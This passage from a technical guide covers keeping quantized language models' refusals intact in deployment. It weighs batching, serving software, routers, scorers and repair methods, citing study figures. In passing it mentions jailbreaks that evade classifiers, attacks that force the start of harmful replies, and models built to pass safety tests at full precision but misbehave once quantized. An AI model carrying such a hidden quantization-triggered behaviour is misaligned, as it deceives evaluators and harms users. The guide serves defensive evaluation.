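Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch and found no overall effect, although the test could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe replies. This imbalance is worth watching, but Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

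The serving program vLLM has a batch-invariant mode meant to give the same result whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. In standard mode, 22 labels changed again, and in batch-invariant mode none did. An operator who needs repeatable refusals can turn this mode on after checking how it affects speed.

Restarting a server can also change answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared quantization with several changes like a restart on the same 2,400 decisions. The table shows how many decisions each one changed. NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format for Nvidia chips.

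| Change | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Raise the batch size from 1 to 8, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| Move from Transformers to vLLM, 16-bit | 8 | 13 |
| Quantize to Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
| Quantize to FP8 | 51 | 39 |
| Quantize to Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
| Quantize to NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

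Quantizing to 4 bits changed at least 3.5% of decisions, and nothing other than quantization changed more than 0.92%. These models pick from a list rather than writing replies, so the ranking of the effects is more likely to carry over to refusals than their exact size. For an NVFP4 build, a restart changed almost as many decisions as 8-bit quantization did. A tester who finds that 20 of 2,400 labels changed after an update should first check how many change after a restart alone.

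Other tests on small models also suggest that server load is a minor concern. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 137* (2026) found that going from one to eight simultaneous requests moved average safety scores by at most 0.4 points. Banterhearts' *Phase 6 Decision Whitepaper* (2026) compared a 16-bit cache with an FP8 cache on models of up to 4 billion parameters, with batches of up to 32, three temperatures, and prefix caching (reusing stored work on text that several prompts share) on or off. None of the 8,976 harmful prompt pairs changed between the two caches, but the models refused every prompt, so the test had no borderline cases on which a small effect would appear.

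An easy way to find the more fragile models is to measure how often their text changes between batch sizes. In Kadadekar's 15-model study, the models whose text changed most often also had the most changed safety labels (a correlation of 0.91). Chimeraforge suggests adding monitoring when more than 15% of replies change, which in its data corresponds to changes in more than 1% of safety labels.

### Changing the serving software

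Moving a model to another serving program can lower its safety score much more than changing the batch size does. In Banterhearts' tests, moving from GGUF files in Ollama to 16-bit weights in vLLM or TGI lowered the score by about 25 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 4 for the 3B model. The score combines refusal, truthfulness and bias tests, all labelled by scripts.

Banterhearts traces the drop to the chat template. A GGUF file carries its own template, while vLLM and TGI take theirs from the files published with the original model. vLLM and TGI gave almost identical results.

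None of the 18 comparisons between programs passed a test for equivalence within 3 points. Some of these failures probably reflect small samples, because even the comparisons between vLLM and TGI failed, though their results barely differed.

A per-request router can have this problem even if nothing changes after launch. Suppose the build runs as a GGUF file in Ollama and the safe baseline runs at 16 bits in vLLM. With Llama 3.2 1B, the baseline could then be less safe than the build, and the router would send flagged requests to the less safe version. The operator should use the same template for both and test the baseline in the program that will serve it.

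The template may also explain part of the large AWQ and GPTQ losses in Banterhearts' earlier data, where the builds and their baselines ran in different programs. An effect of 25 points would not explain all of Llama 3.2 1B's loss of more than 60 points, but the 25 points is an average over several kinds of test, and the effect on refusals alone could be larger.

The choice of program also affects larger models, at least on ordinary benchmarks. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in five serving programs, with the same weights, settings and hardware. Scores differed by up to 16.6 points. The causes included prefix caching, custom GPU routines, and different defaults for processing the model's token scores.

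A model's safety also depends on the software around it. *i used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding* reports 62,808 observations of six frontier models in four deployment setups. The same scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions) made one model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to tell users what they want to hear, and made another more so. An operator who approves a build for chat and later puts it inside an agent needs to test it again in that setup.

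### Requests the test left out

Kadadekar, Kaya, and Xu and colleagues used harmful prompts in English, which give an operator with Turkish-speaking users no direct evidence about refusals in Turkish. The operator can translate part of the prompt set, ask a fluent speaker to check the translation, and run it through both versions of the model. Each language needs a full sample of its own. The speaker should also check some of the judge's labels, because a judge that works well in English may not work well in Turkish.

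Long conversations and long prompts can expose safety losses that single-turn tests miss. Chimeraforge tested both kinds of attack on quantized models and found that some often succeeded against heavily quantized builds. But quantization did not weaken the models more against multi-turn attacks than against direct ones. A single-turn test is therefore a useful first screen for a chat service, though it doesn't replace a test with realistic conversations. The attack success rates are uncertain by around 15 points because the two judge models agreed only slightly more often than chance.

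A stored score also doesn't cover jailbreaks invented after the test, though the operator can add them to the prompt set and rerun the test. Someone can also build a model to pass safety tests at full precision and misbehave once quantized, so the operator has to test the quantized file itself.

### What a per-request router would recover

A router that scores each reply can catch a harmful one whatever the cause, including a new template, a higher temperature or a restart. Kaya's forced-start test on Qwen2.5-3B gives an idea of how much safety this could recover. The judge labelled both versions' replies harmful on 68 of the 562 prompts, only the 4-bit build's reply harmful on another 68, and only the original's harmful on 33.

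Suppose the scorer flags every harmful reply from the build and the user gets the baseline's reply instead.

| Version serving the 562 prompts | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| 4-bit build alone | 136 (24.2%) |
| Baseline alone | 101 (18.0%) |
| Build, with flagged replies replaced by the baseline's | 68 (12.1%) |

The router does better than the baseline alone because a harmful reply gets through only when both versions produce one. A real scorer misses some, and if it catches a fraction *d* of the build's harmful replies, with each equally likely to be caught, 136 − 68*d* remain. At *d* = 0.52 the result equals the baseline's, so even a mediocre scorer would make up for the loss in this build. The example is artificial because every reply began with forced words, and it relies on a judge that missed many of the replies Kaya considered harmful.

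The router replaces harmful replies whether they come from quantization damage or ordinary variation between builds. Kaya's 8-bit build of the same model showed no significant shift, but 54 of its labels differed from the original's, and on about 29 of those prompts only the 8-bit build gave a harmful reply. A perfect scorer would have flagged those replies too, and the baseline would have replaced them with harmless ones. This helps the user, but successful fallbacks in the log, even many of them, don't show that quantization has damaged the build.

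The log is misleading because it counts changes in only one direction. The router never runs the baseline when the build's reply is safe, so the log omits the prompts on which the baseline would have done worse. To measure the refusal loss, the operator still has to run the same prompts through both versions.

A router that scores only prompts recovers less, because a jailbreak that fools the build may also fool the scorer. Scorers can also fail on unfamiliar languages. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* ran test scenarios through three guards, using policies written in English and Farsi. An operator could test a scorer the same way in each language the service supports.

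A per-request router can access the whole conversation, but that helps only if the scorer reads it. Uber's guard accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so a similar guard could not score a long chat in one piece. Some attacks are also hard to recognise from a single request. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* points to jailbreaks that improve over repeated attempts and evade the strongest classifiers that inspect prompts and replies one at a time.

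Quantizing the scorer can change its decisions too. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of the decisions of a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, although its accuracy changed by only 0.07 points. For a judge based on Qwen2.5-3B, the rounding changed 37.6% of decisions. An operator who quantizes the scorer to save memory should therefore choose its threshold again afterwards.

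### Changes that void a stored score

In the Phase 6 whitepaper and the *Phase 4 Decision Whitepaper* (2026), Banterhearts lists the conditions under which its results are no longer valid, including a new model family, quantization method, cache format, serving program, temperature range or safety classifier. The table combines those lists with the evidence above.

| Change | What to do before relying on the score |
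|---|---|
| Model file, quantization method or number of bits | Run the full test on the new file |
| Precision or format of the key-value cache | Run the full test |
| Serving program, its version or the chat template | Compare the token IDs that reach the model, then run the full test on both versions |
| System prompt, tools or agent program | Run the full test on both versions |
| Temperature or another sampling setting | Run each prompt several times at the new setting, on both versions |
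| Batch limit, type of GPU or number of GPUs | Compare the replies with the stored ones, and run the full test if more than 15% differ |
| Longer context, new language or new group of users | Test both versions on prompts of that kind |
| Judge model or keyword list | Relabel the stored replies from both versions |
| A new type of jailbreak | Add examples and run them through both versions |

The 15% figure comes from tests of batch size, so it is only a rough guide for a change of GPU. Relabelling the responses can also change the score greatly. For Phi-2 in GPTQ, Banterhearts reports a refusal rate of 3.2% when responses are labelled by keywords and 41.9% when they are labelled by a judge model.

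A routine restart should not void a score, because even the noisiest restart that Blagojevich and Sunderland measured changed less than 1% of decisions.

Customers who rent a model from a host often can't tell when one of these changes has happened. *the name is not the model* lists parts of a hosted service that can change while the model's name stays the same, including the weights, the system instructions, the safety filters, the serving software and the provider. These customers need to retest on a schedule. The Phase 4 whitepaper suggests quarterly re-evaluation, which would also catch changes that an operator's staff forgot to record.

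### Checking the score against live traffic

Between full tests, an operator can send a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts through the live server, for example every night, and compare the labels with the stored ones. The Phase 6 whitepaper recommends raising an alarm if even one refusal of a harmful prompt changes. That works for prompts the model refuses every time. On borderline prompts the alarm would go off constantly, so the net change in refusals is a better signal there. With 400 prompts and 10% churn, chance would rarely produce a net fall of 13 or more refusals. A nightly check could still show such a fall by chance several times a year, so rerunning the set is a sensible first response.

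A fixed test set can't show whether users' requests have changed. To find out, the operator has to sample real requests, where its privacy terms allow it. Harmful requests are usually rare. If one in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten.

Kaya's method of reading a larger share of some groups of replies than of others also works here. A configuration-level router has no scorer, but the operator can run one overnight on saved requests, when its speed hardly matters. Suppose the service receives a million requests a month and the scorer flags 2,000 of them. The operator labels all 2,000 and finds 1,200 harmful requests, then labels a random 5,000 of the other 998,000 and finds two more. Each of those two represents about 200 requests, so the operator estimates that there are about 400 harmful requests among those the scorer didn't flag, and about 1,600 in total.

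The second part of the estimate is very uncertain, since finding two missed requests is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 50 to 1,400. But the operator can't skip it, because it is the only part that includes attacks the scorer doesn't recognise.

The operator then replays a sample of the harmful requests, each with its earlier conversation, through the build and the baseline under the live settings. The paired test gives the refusal loss on current traffic. The replies that users received are not enough to measure this loss, because they don't show whether the baseline would have refused the same requests.

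The timing of these samples can depend on the traffic. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test* proposes testing incoming prompts as a group for a statistical difference from normal traffic. A difference is a reason to take a new sample early, though it doesn't show that the build has lost refusals. If only the mix of familiar requests has changed, and the registry holds a separate loss for each kind of request, the operator can recalculate the expected loss from the new shares without running either model.

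## Choosing between the two routers, or using both

A per-request router usually keeps more of the savings from quantization, but it works only as well as its scorer. The better choice depends mainly on how much the build's refusals have declined and what share of harmful requests the scorer catches. The operator should also consider replacing or repairing the build, which may remove the need for a router.

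### Three designs on one workload

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. The safe baseline refuses 90% of harmful requests and the build refuses 40%, a refusal loss of 50 points. A scorer that reads prompts catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. All these figures are invented, though some guards described earlier come close to them. The scorer flags

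0.95 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 950 + 9,990 = 10,940 requests.

The scorer flags 1.1% of the traffic, and only about 9% of the flagged requests are harmful. It misses 50 harmful requests. The quantized build answers 30 of those, whereas the baseline would have answered 5.

A configuration-level router rejects the build and sends every request to the baseline. An operator who uses both routers also rejects it, but then looks for a better build to use with the scorer. The last row of the table is for an operator who finds a 4-bit build with a 3-point loss.

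| Design | Requests sent to the baseline per day | Harmful requests answered per day |
|---|---|---|
| Build with no router | 0 | 600 |
| Configuration-level router | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Per-request router | 10,940 | 125 |
| Both, with a better build | 10,940 | about 102 |

The per-request router prevents 475 of the 500 extra harmful answers by sending 1.1% of the traffic to the baseline. An operator who can accept the other 25 has little reason to send all traffic there.

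Most flags are false because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If the scorer wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, it would flag 1,949 of every million requests, and almost half of those would be harmful. If it wrongly flagged 3.7%, the rate Uber measured for its guard, it would flag about 37,900, and 2.5% of those would be harmful.

A false flag does less damage in this router than in a filter that blocks requests, because the user still gets an answer from the slower baseline. The operator can therefore set a more sensitive threshold than a filter could use. If a lower threshold caught 99% of harmful requests and flagged 5% of harmless ones, the baseline would receive 50,940 requests a day, and only 10 harmful requests a day would reach the build.

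### A smaller loss, a weaker scorer or a stricter delay limit

If the build is as likely to refuse the requests that the scorer misses as any other harmful request, then

remaining loss = refusal loss × share of harmful requests missed.

This puts the two routers on the same scale. The operator can compare the remaining loss with the limit used to approve a build.

| Refusal loss | Scorer catches | Extra harmful answers per day, no router | Extra with the scorer | Remaining loss (points) |
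|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 95% | 500 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 50 points | 70% | 500 | 150 | 15 |
| 3 points | 95% | 30 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 points | 70% | 30 | 9 | 0.9 |

With a 10-point limit, the build that lost 50 points passes with the 95% scorer but fails with the 70% one, because the scorer has to catch at least 1 − 10/50, or 80%, of harmful requests. With a 5-point limit, it has to catch at least 90%.

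The formula underestimates the remaining loss when the same jailbreak fools both the scorer and the build. In the worst case, the build would answer all 50 missed requests and the baseline would have refused them all, so the remaining loss would be 5 points instead of 2.5. The operator should measure the scorer's catch rate on prompts that the build answered and the baseline refused, because its catch rate on ordinary harmful prompts may be much higher.

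Neither router is very attractive for the build that lost 3 points. Sending everything to the baseline would move about 33,000 requests for each harmful answer prevented, compared with 2,000 for the build that lost 50 points. The 95% scorer would move about 380, compared with 23. Most operators could approve this build without a router if the test was large enough to show that the loss really is about 3 points.

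A strict delay limit can rule out either design. A blocking check of 38 milliseconds is too slow for a service that has only 20 milliseconds to spare before the first token. A limit on the time per output token can rule out sending every request to the baseline. At llama.cpp's speeds for Llama 3.1 8B, the F16 baseline takes 34 milliseconds per token, so it can't meet a 20-millisecond limit. If 99% of requests must meet that limit, the per-request router just misses the target, because it sends 1.1% to the baseline. Reducing false flags from 1% to 0.9% would bring that share just below 1%.

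### Rejecting the worst builds, then scoring requests

In Technical Report 163, Chimeraforge suggests using both kinds of protection together. A configuration-level router would remove the most unstable configurations, and a per-request defence would check the requests sent to the rest. Chimeraforge proposes this as future work and has not tested it.

An operator with several builds has the most to gain. Suppose the same million requests are spread evenly over ten builds of different models, each with its own baseline. One build has lost 50 points, three have lost 6 and six have lost nothing. Without a router, the ten builds together would give 68 extra harmful answers a day. The configuration-level router has a 10-point limit, so it replaces only the worst build. The table shows the extra harmful answers per day, including when the scorer fails and the builds keep answering.

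| Design | Requests sent to baselines | Scorer catches 95% | Scorer catches 70% | Scorer down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration-level router | 100,000 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Per-request router | about 11,000 | 3 | 20 | 68 |
| Both | about 110,000 | 1 | 5 | 18 |

When the scorer works well, adding the configuration-level router prevents only two or three more harmful answers a day but sends nine times as much traffic to the safe baseline as the scorer does alone. The added router is mainly useful for limiting the damage when the scorer fails or does not detect an attack.

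The operator can score requests only for the three builds that lost 6 points, since the six builds with no loss have no refusals to recover. This gives the same result in the table and removes the check from 600,000 requests a day. The six builds still need retesting because their loss can change with the server settings.

The first layer works only if the operator keeps its limit fixed. An operator who approves a build with a 30-point loss because they expect the scorer to catch it is relying on the scorer alone.

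### Deciding by product, customer group or language

The operator can also decide once for each group of requests, a middle option between deciding per configuration and per request. The registry then holds a separate test result for each product, customer group or language, and the server chooses the quantized or baseline version using information it already has, such as the API key. Choosing this way takes almost no time and needs no scorer, but both versions have to stay available.

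This is most useful when one group sends a large share of the harmful requests. In the earlier example, a free service receives 5% of the traffic and half of the harmful requests. Sending that service's traffic to the baseline would move 50,000 requests a day and prevent 250 of the 500 extra harmful answers from the build that lost 50 points. That is 200 requests moved per answer prevented, a tenth as many as moving everyone would require, but still more than with the 95% scorer.

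The language of a request can matter just as much. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models and several quantized versions of each on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. Quantizing Qwen-2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ hardly changed the share of safe replies in English (87.1% to 87.0%), but lowered it from 81.3% to 74.5% in Korean and from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic. An operator could use the quantized model for English requests and send Korean and Arabic ones to the baseline.

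The real refusal losses may be smaller than these falls, because some of the replies that stopped being safe may have become irrelevant or nonsensical, which the judge counted as a separate category. The baseline may also be too weak to help. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to only 15.2% of the Korean requests at full precision, so an operator with Korean users would need another model or a repair.

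A group rule works only if users can't easily choose their group. Someone with an English account can write in Korean, so a language rule has to detect the language of each request. If the free service refuses a request, the user can open a paid account, so the operator should watch for harmful requests moving to products that still use the build.

### Replacing the build with another one

The easiest alternative to a router is a different build, and an 8-bit build is the obvious one to try first. In a multilingual test by Al Hakim and colleagues, the 8-bit methods FP8 and LLM.int8() lowered the share of safe replies by at most 2.4 and 3.6 percentage points, respectively.

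Other 8-bit methods did worse. With SmoothQuant, which also rounds activations to 8 bits, Gemma-7B produced only invalid or irrelevant replies, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.4 points in Arabic. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 8-bit AWQ on Llama-2-7B-Chat with an attack that varies the sampling settings. The attack's success rate was 3.4 to 15.9 points higher than on the original model, depending on the setting, so the operator still has to test an 8-bit build.

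A per-request router makes more sense for large services than for small ones. An 8-bit build needs nearly twice the memory of a 4-bit one, but a small service may still use less memory with 8-bit copies than with a router, which also needs a 16-bit baseline. For a 70-billion-parameter model at the server speeds assumed in the earlier pool example, the average rate for a million requests a day requires three copies at either precision. Three 8-bit copies hold about 223 GB of weights, while three 4-bit copies and one 16-bit baseline hold about 258 GB. At 100 requests a second, the 4-bit copies and their shared baseline take 928 GB, while 8-bit copies would take at least 1,490 GB.

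If 8 bits take too much memory, the operator can try another 4-bit format. Kaya's Q4_K_M build of Qwen2.5-3B, which averages 5.0 bits per weight, did not shift significantly. But another program's build, also at 5.0 bits, had a harmful-reply rate 4.1 points higher than the original's in the forced-start test. Adding a few bits to a failing build does not reliably fix it. A version with some parts at 6 bits shifted by 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary 4-bit build.

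### Retraining the weights that matter for safety

Q-resafe repairs a model after quantization. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues generate one reply from the original model and one from the quantized model. They then train the quantized model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely. They always treat the original model's reply as the preferred one, so nobody has to label the pairs.

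To limit side effects, the method updates only the 60% of weights that matter most for safety. It ranks the weights by multiplying each one's value by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the model's error on the calibration prompts. It then rounds the changes to the build's format, so the repaired model keeps its low precision.

On a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair took 1.2 GPU-hours and cut the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the original model. Updating only 20% of the weights took half an hour but left the rate at 13.9%. In 2-bit form, the repaired model still had a rate of 12.4%, so the method does not make every precision safe.

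The drop from 42.2% overstates how much rounding damage the method can repair, because most of the builds in the study had also been fine-tuned, which weakens refusals by itself. AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it better isolates the effect of rounding. Across six sampling settings, 4-bit AWQ raised Llama's attack success by 4.5 to 17.3 points. When Chen and colleagues kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and skipped the training step, attack success rose by at most 1.3 points. This is strong evidence for protecting those weights, but it doesn't show whether the training step helps.

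### Keeping critical weights at high precision

Al Hakim and colleagues developed the idea of protecting weights further. Their method estimates how sensitive the model's safety is to each weight and subtracts the weight's importance for general ability:

safety score = sensitivity on safety examples − β × sensitivity on general examples.

Here, β sets how much general ability counts. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, and quantizes the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. It needs 128 examples for each kind of sensitivity but no retraining. The table shows the share of safe replies in the multilingual test.

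| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

The protected builds recovered everything that AWQ had lost and refused far more often than the originals. Preserving the original weights can't explain a rise from 15.2% to 66.1% in Korean, because the original model had the same weights and did not refuse. The errors in the other 40% of weights may push the model towards refusal, as rounding error did in Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya's build also refused more harmless requests, so an operator should test harmless Korean and Arabic prompts before trusting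 these gains.

Memory use is the larger problem. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which is more than an 8-bit build uses. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 20% version produced fewer harmful replies than the original on two English tests, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points. The multilingual results are for the 60% version, so they don't show that the 20% version would help Korean or Arabic users.

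### Repairing a fine-tuned model while quantizing it

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses safety damage that occurs before quantization. Fine-tuning a chat model for a particular job can weaken its refusals. When that happens, the higher-precision version is unsafe too, so routing to it would not help.

Q-realign repairs the model during quantization. It first trains a simple classifier at each layer of the original chat model to distinguish activations from harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. The quantizer then adjusts its scales and clipping limits so that activations from harmless prompts stay close to those of the fine-tuned model, while activations from harmful prompts move further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model tends to refuse.

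Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that was 10% harmful, and the model then gave harmful replies to 44.2% of the test prompts. Q-realign cut this to 8.7% with 8-bit weights and activations, while accuracy fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, harmful replies fell to 13.6% and accuracy to 45.4%. Q-realign took 1.4 GPU-hours and 7 GB of GPU memory, or about 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

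A model can also get a low harmful score because it no longer works. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, the score fell to 2.9%, but accuracy dropped to 28.4% and the replies became less coherent. Tan and colleagues did not test whether Q-realign restores refusals that rounding alone has removed, so an operator whose original model is sound should try an 8-bit build or Q-resafe first.

All three methods take little computing time on models of this size. Testing the repaired model takes more work, because each repair produces a new file with its own rounding errors. Routing to an existing baseline is quicker to set up, so an operator can use it while preparing and testing a repair.

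### Changing the reply as the model writes it

Chimeraforge compares its router with a per-request defence that it calls "Safe-Sentinel Detection" and describes as inserting a short probe into the model's input. It cites *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) for this defence, but that paper describes a different method that uses no probe.

Wang and colleagues build on speculative sampling, a way to speed up a large model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those it accepts. They trained the small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, to return to refusing even after a reply has begun to comply. The two models tend to agree on harmless requests, but on a jailbreak the large model may comply while the small one refuses, so the share of accepted draft tokens falls.

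The program recalculates this share after every few tokens and uses it to decide how much influence the small model gets. It scores each possible next token as

score = *P*(large) + α × (*P*(small) − *P*(large)),

where *P* is the probability that each model gives the token. For the Llama models, α is 0.3 when the models agree and 0.8 when they don't. If the large model gives a refusing word a probability of 0.2 and the small model gives it 0.9, the score is 0.41 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. When the models disagree, the program also considers the top choices of either model, so the large model can't exclude a refusal by ranking it too low.

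In attacks that forced the first ten tokens of a harmful reply, attack success fell from 33.0% to 3.6% for Llama-2-7B and from 68.2% to 10.9% for Vicuna-7B. False refusals of harmless requests rose only from 20.0% to 20.8% for Llama-2-7B, according to a judge model. The method also cut the time per token by 11% for Llama-2-7B and 29% for the 13B version. The main drawback was that the 13B model's mathematics score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

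An operator could add this as a second layer without keeping a safe baseline in memory, since it needs only a small model with the same vocabulary. Wang and colleagues did not compare quantized builds with their originals, so its effect on refusal loss is unknown. A later design, *SafeSpec* (2026), instead puts the safety check inside the large model, where a small added component estimates risk in the same pass that checks the drafted tokens.

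### A decision procedure

The order below puts the cheaper and simpler options first.

1. Is there a measured loss? Run the paired test on the exact file and settings, with separate results for plain requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests and each language. If every loss is within the limit and the build does not refuse too many harmless requests, deploy it without a router.
2. Is quantization of the weights the cause? Check the chat template and the serving program. If the key-value cache is to blame, give its channels separate scales or return it to 16 bits.
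3. Will another build pass? Test an 8-bit build, then another 4-bit format. If one passes and fits in memory, use it and stop here.
4. Is the baseline good enough? If it refuses too few harmful requests or is too slow for the service, neither router will help. Repair the build or choose another model.
5. Does the loss affect only some users? If it is limited to one product, customer group or language, send that group to the baseline.
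6. Can a scorer catch enough? Divide the limit by the refusal loss and subtract the result from 1 to find the share that it must catch. Measure this on prompts that the build answers and the baseline refuses, then run the scorer in shadow mode to count its false flags.
7. Would the service still be acceptable if the scorer failed? If so, a per-request router is enough. If not, reject the build and use the baseline until a better build or a repair passes. The scorer can then protect the replacement.
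8. Who rechecks it? Name one person who owns the registry entry, the scorer's threshold and the date of the next test. That person also has to hear about every change to the model file, the serving software and the system prompt.

Operators who serve one small model will often finish at the third step. The later steps matter more to those who serve many builds or whose traffic is too heavy to run at 8 bits.

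### Signs that a choice is failing

The person who rechecks the system needs to know what to look for, because each design fails in its own way.

| Choice | Signs of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Approved build, no router | The fixed prompt set shows repeated net falls in refusals, or a running file has no registry entry | Move traffic to the baseline and run the full test |
| Baseline for all traffic | Replies miss the delay limit, or staff switch to an untested build at busy times | Test an 8-bit build or add capacity |
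| Per-request router | Random samples of unflagged traffic contain more harmful requests, the scorer times out, or the baseline's queue grows | Retest the scorer, limit requests per user and check the overflow rule |
| Rule for each group | Harmful requests rise in groups that still use the build | Extend the rule or add a scorer |
| Repaired build | Refusals of harmless requests rise, accuracy falls, or a new model version arrives without the repair | Return to the baseline, then repeat the repair and the test |
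| Both routers | The operator keeps raising the limit for rejecting builds, or most protection now comes from the scorer | Restore the limit and measure the loss with the scorer turned off |

A fall in flagged requests may mean that users are sending fewer harmful requests, or that attackers have found wording the scorer misses. Labelling a sample of unflagged requests would show which.
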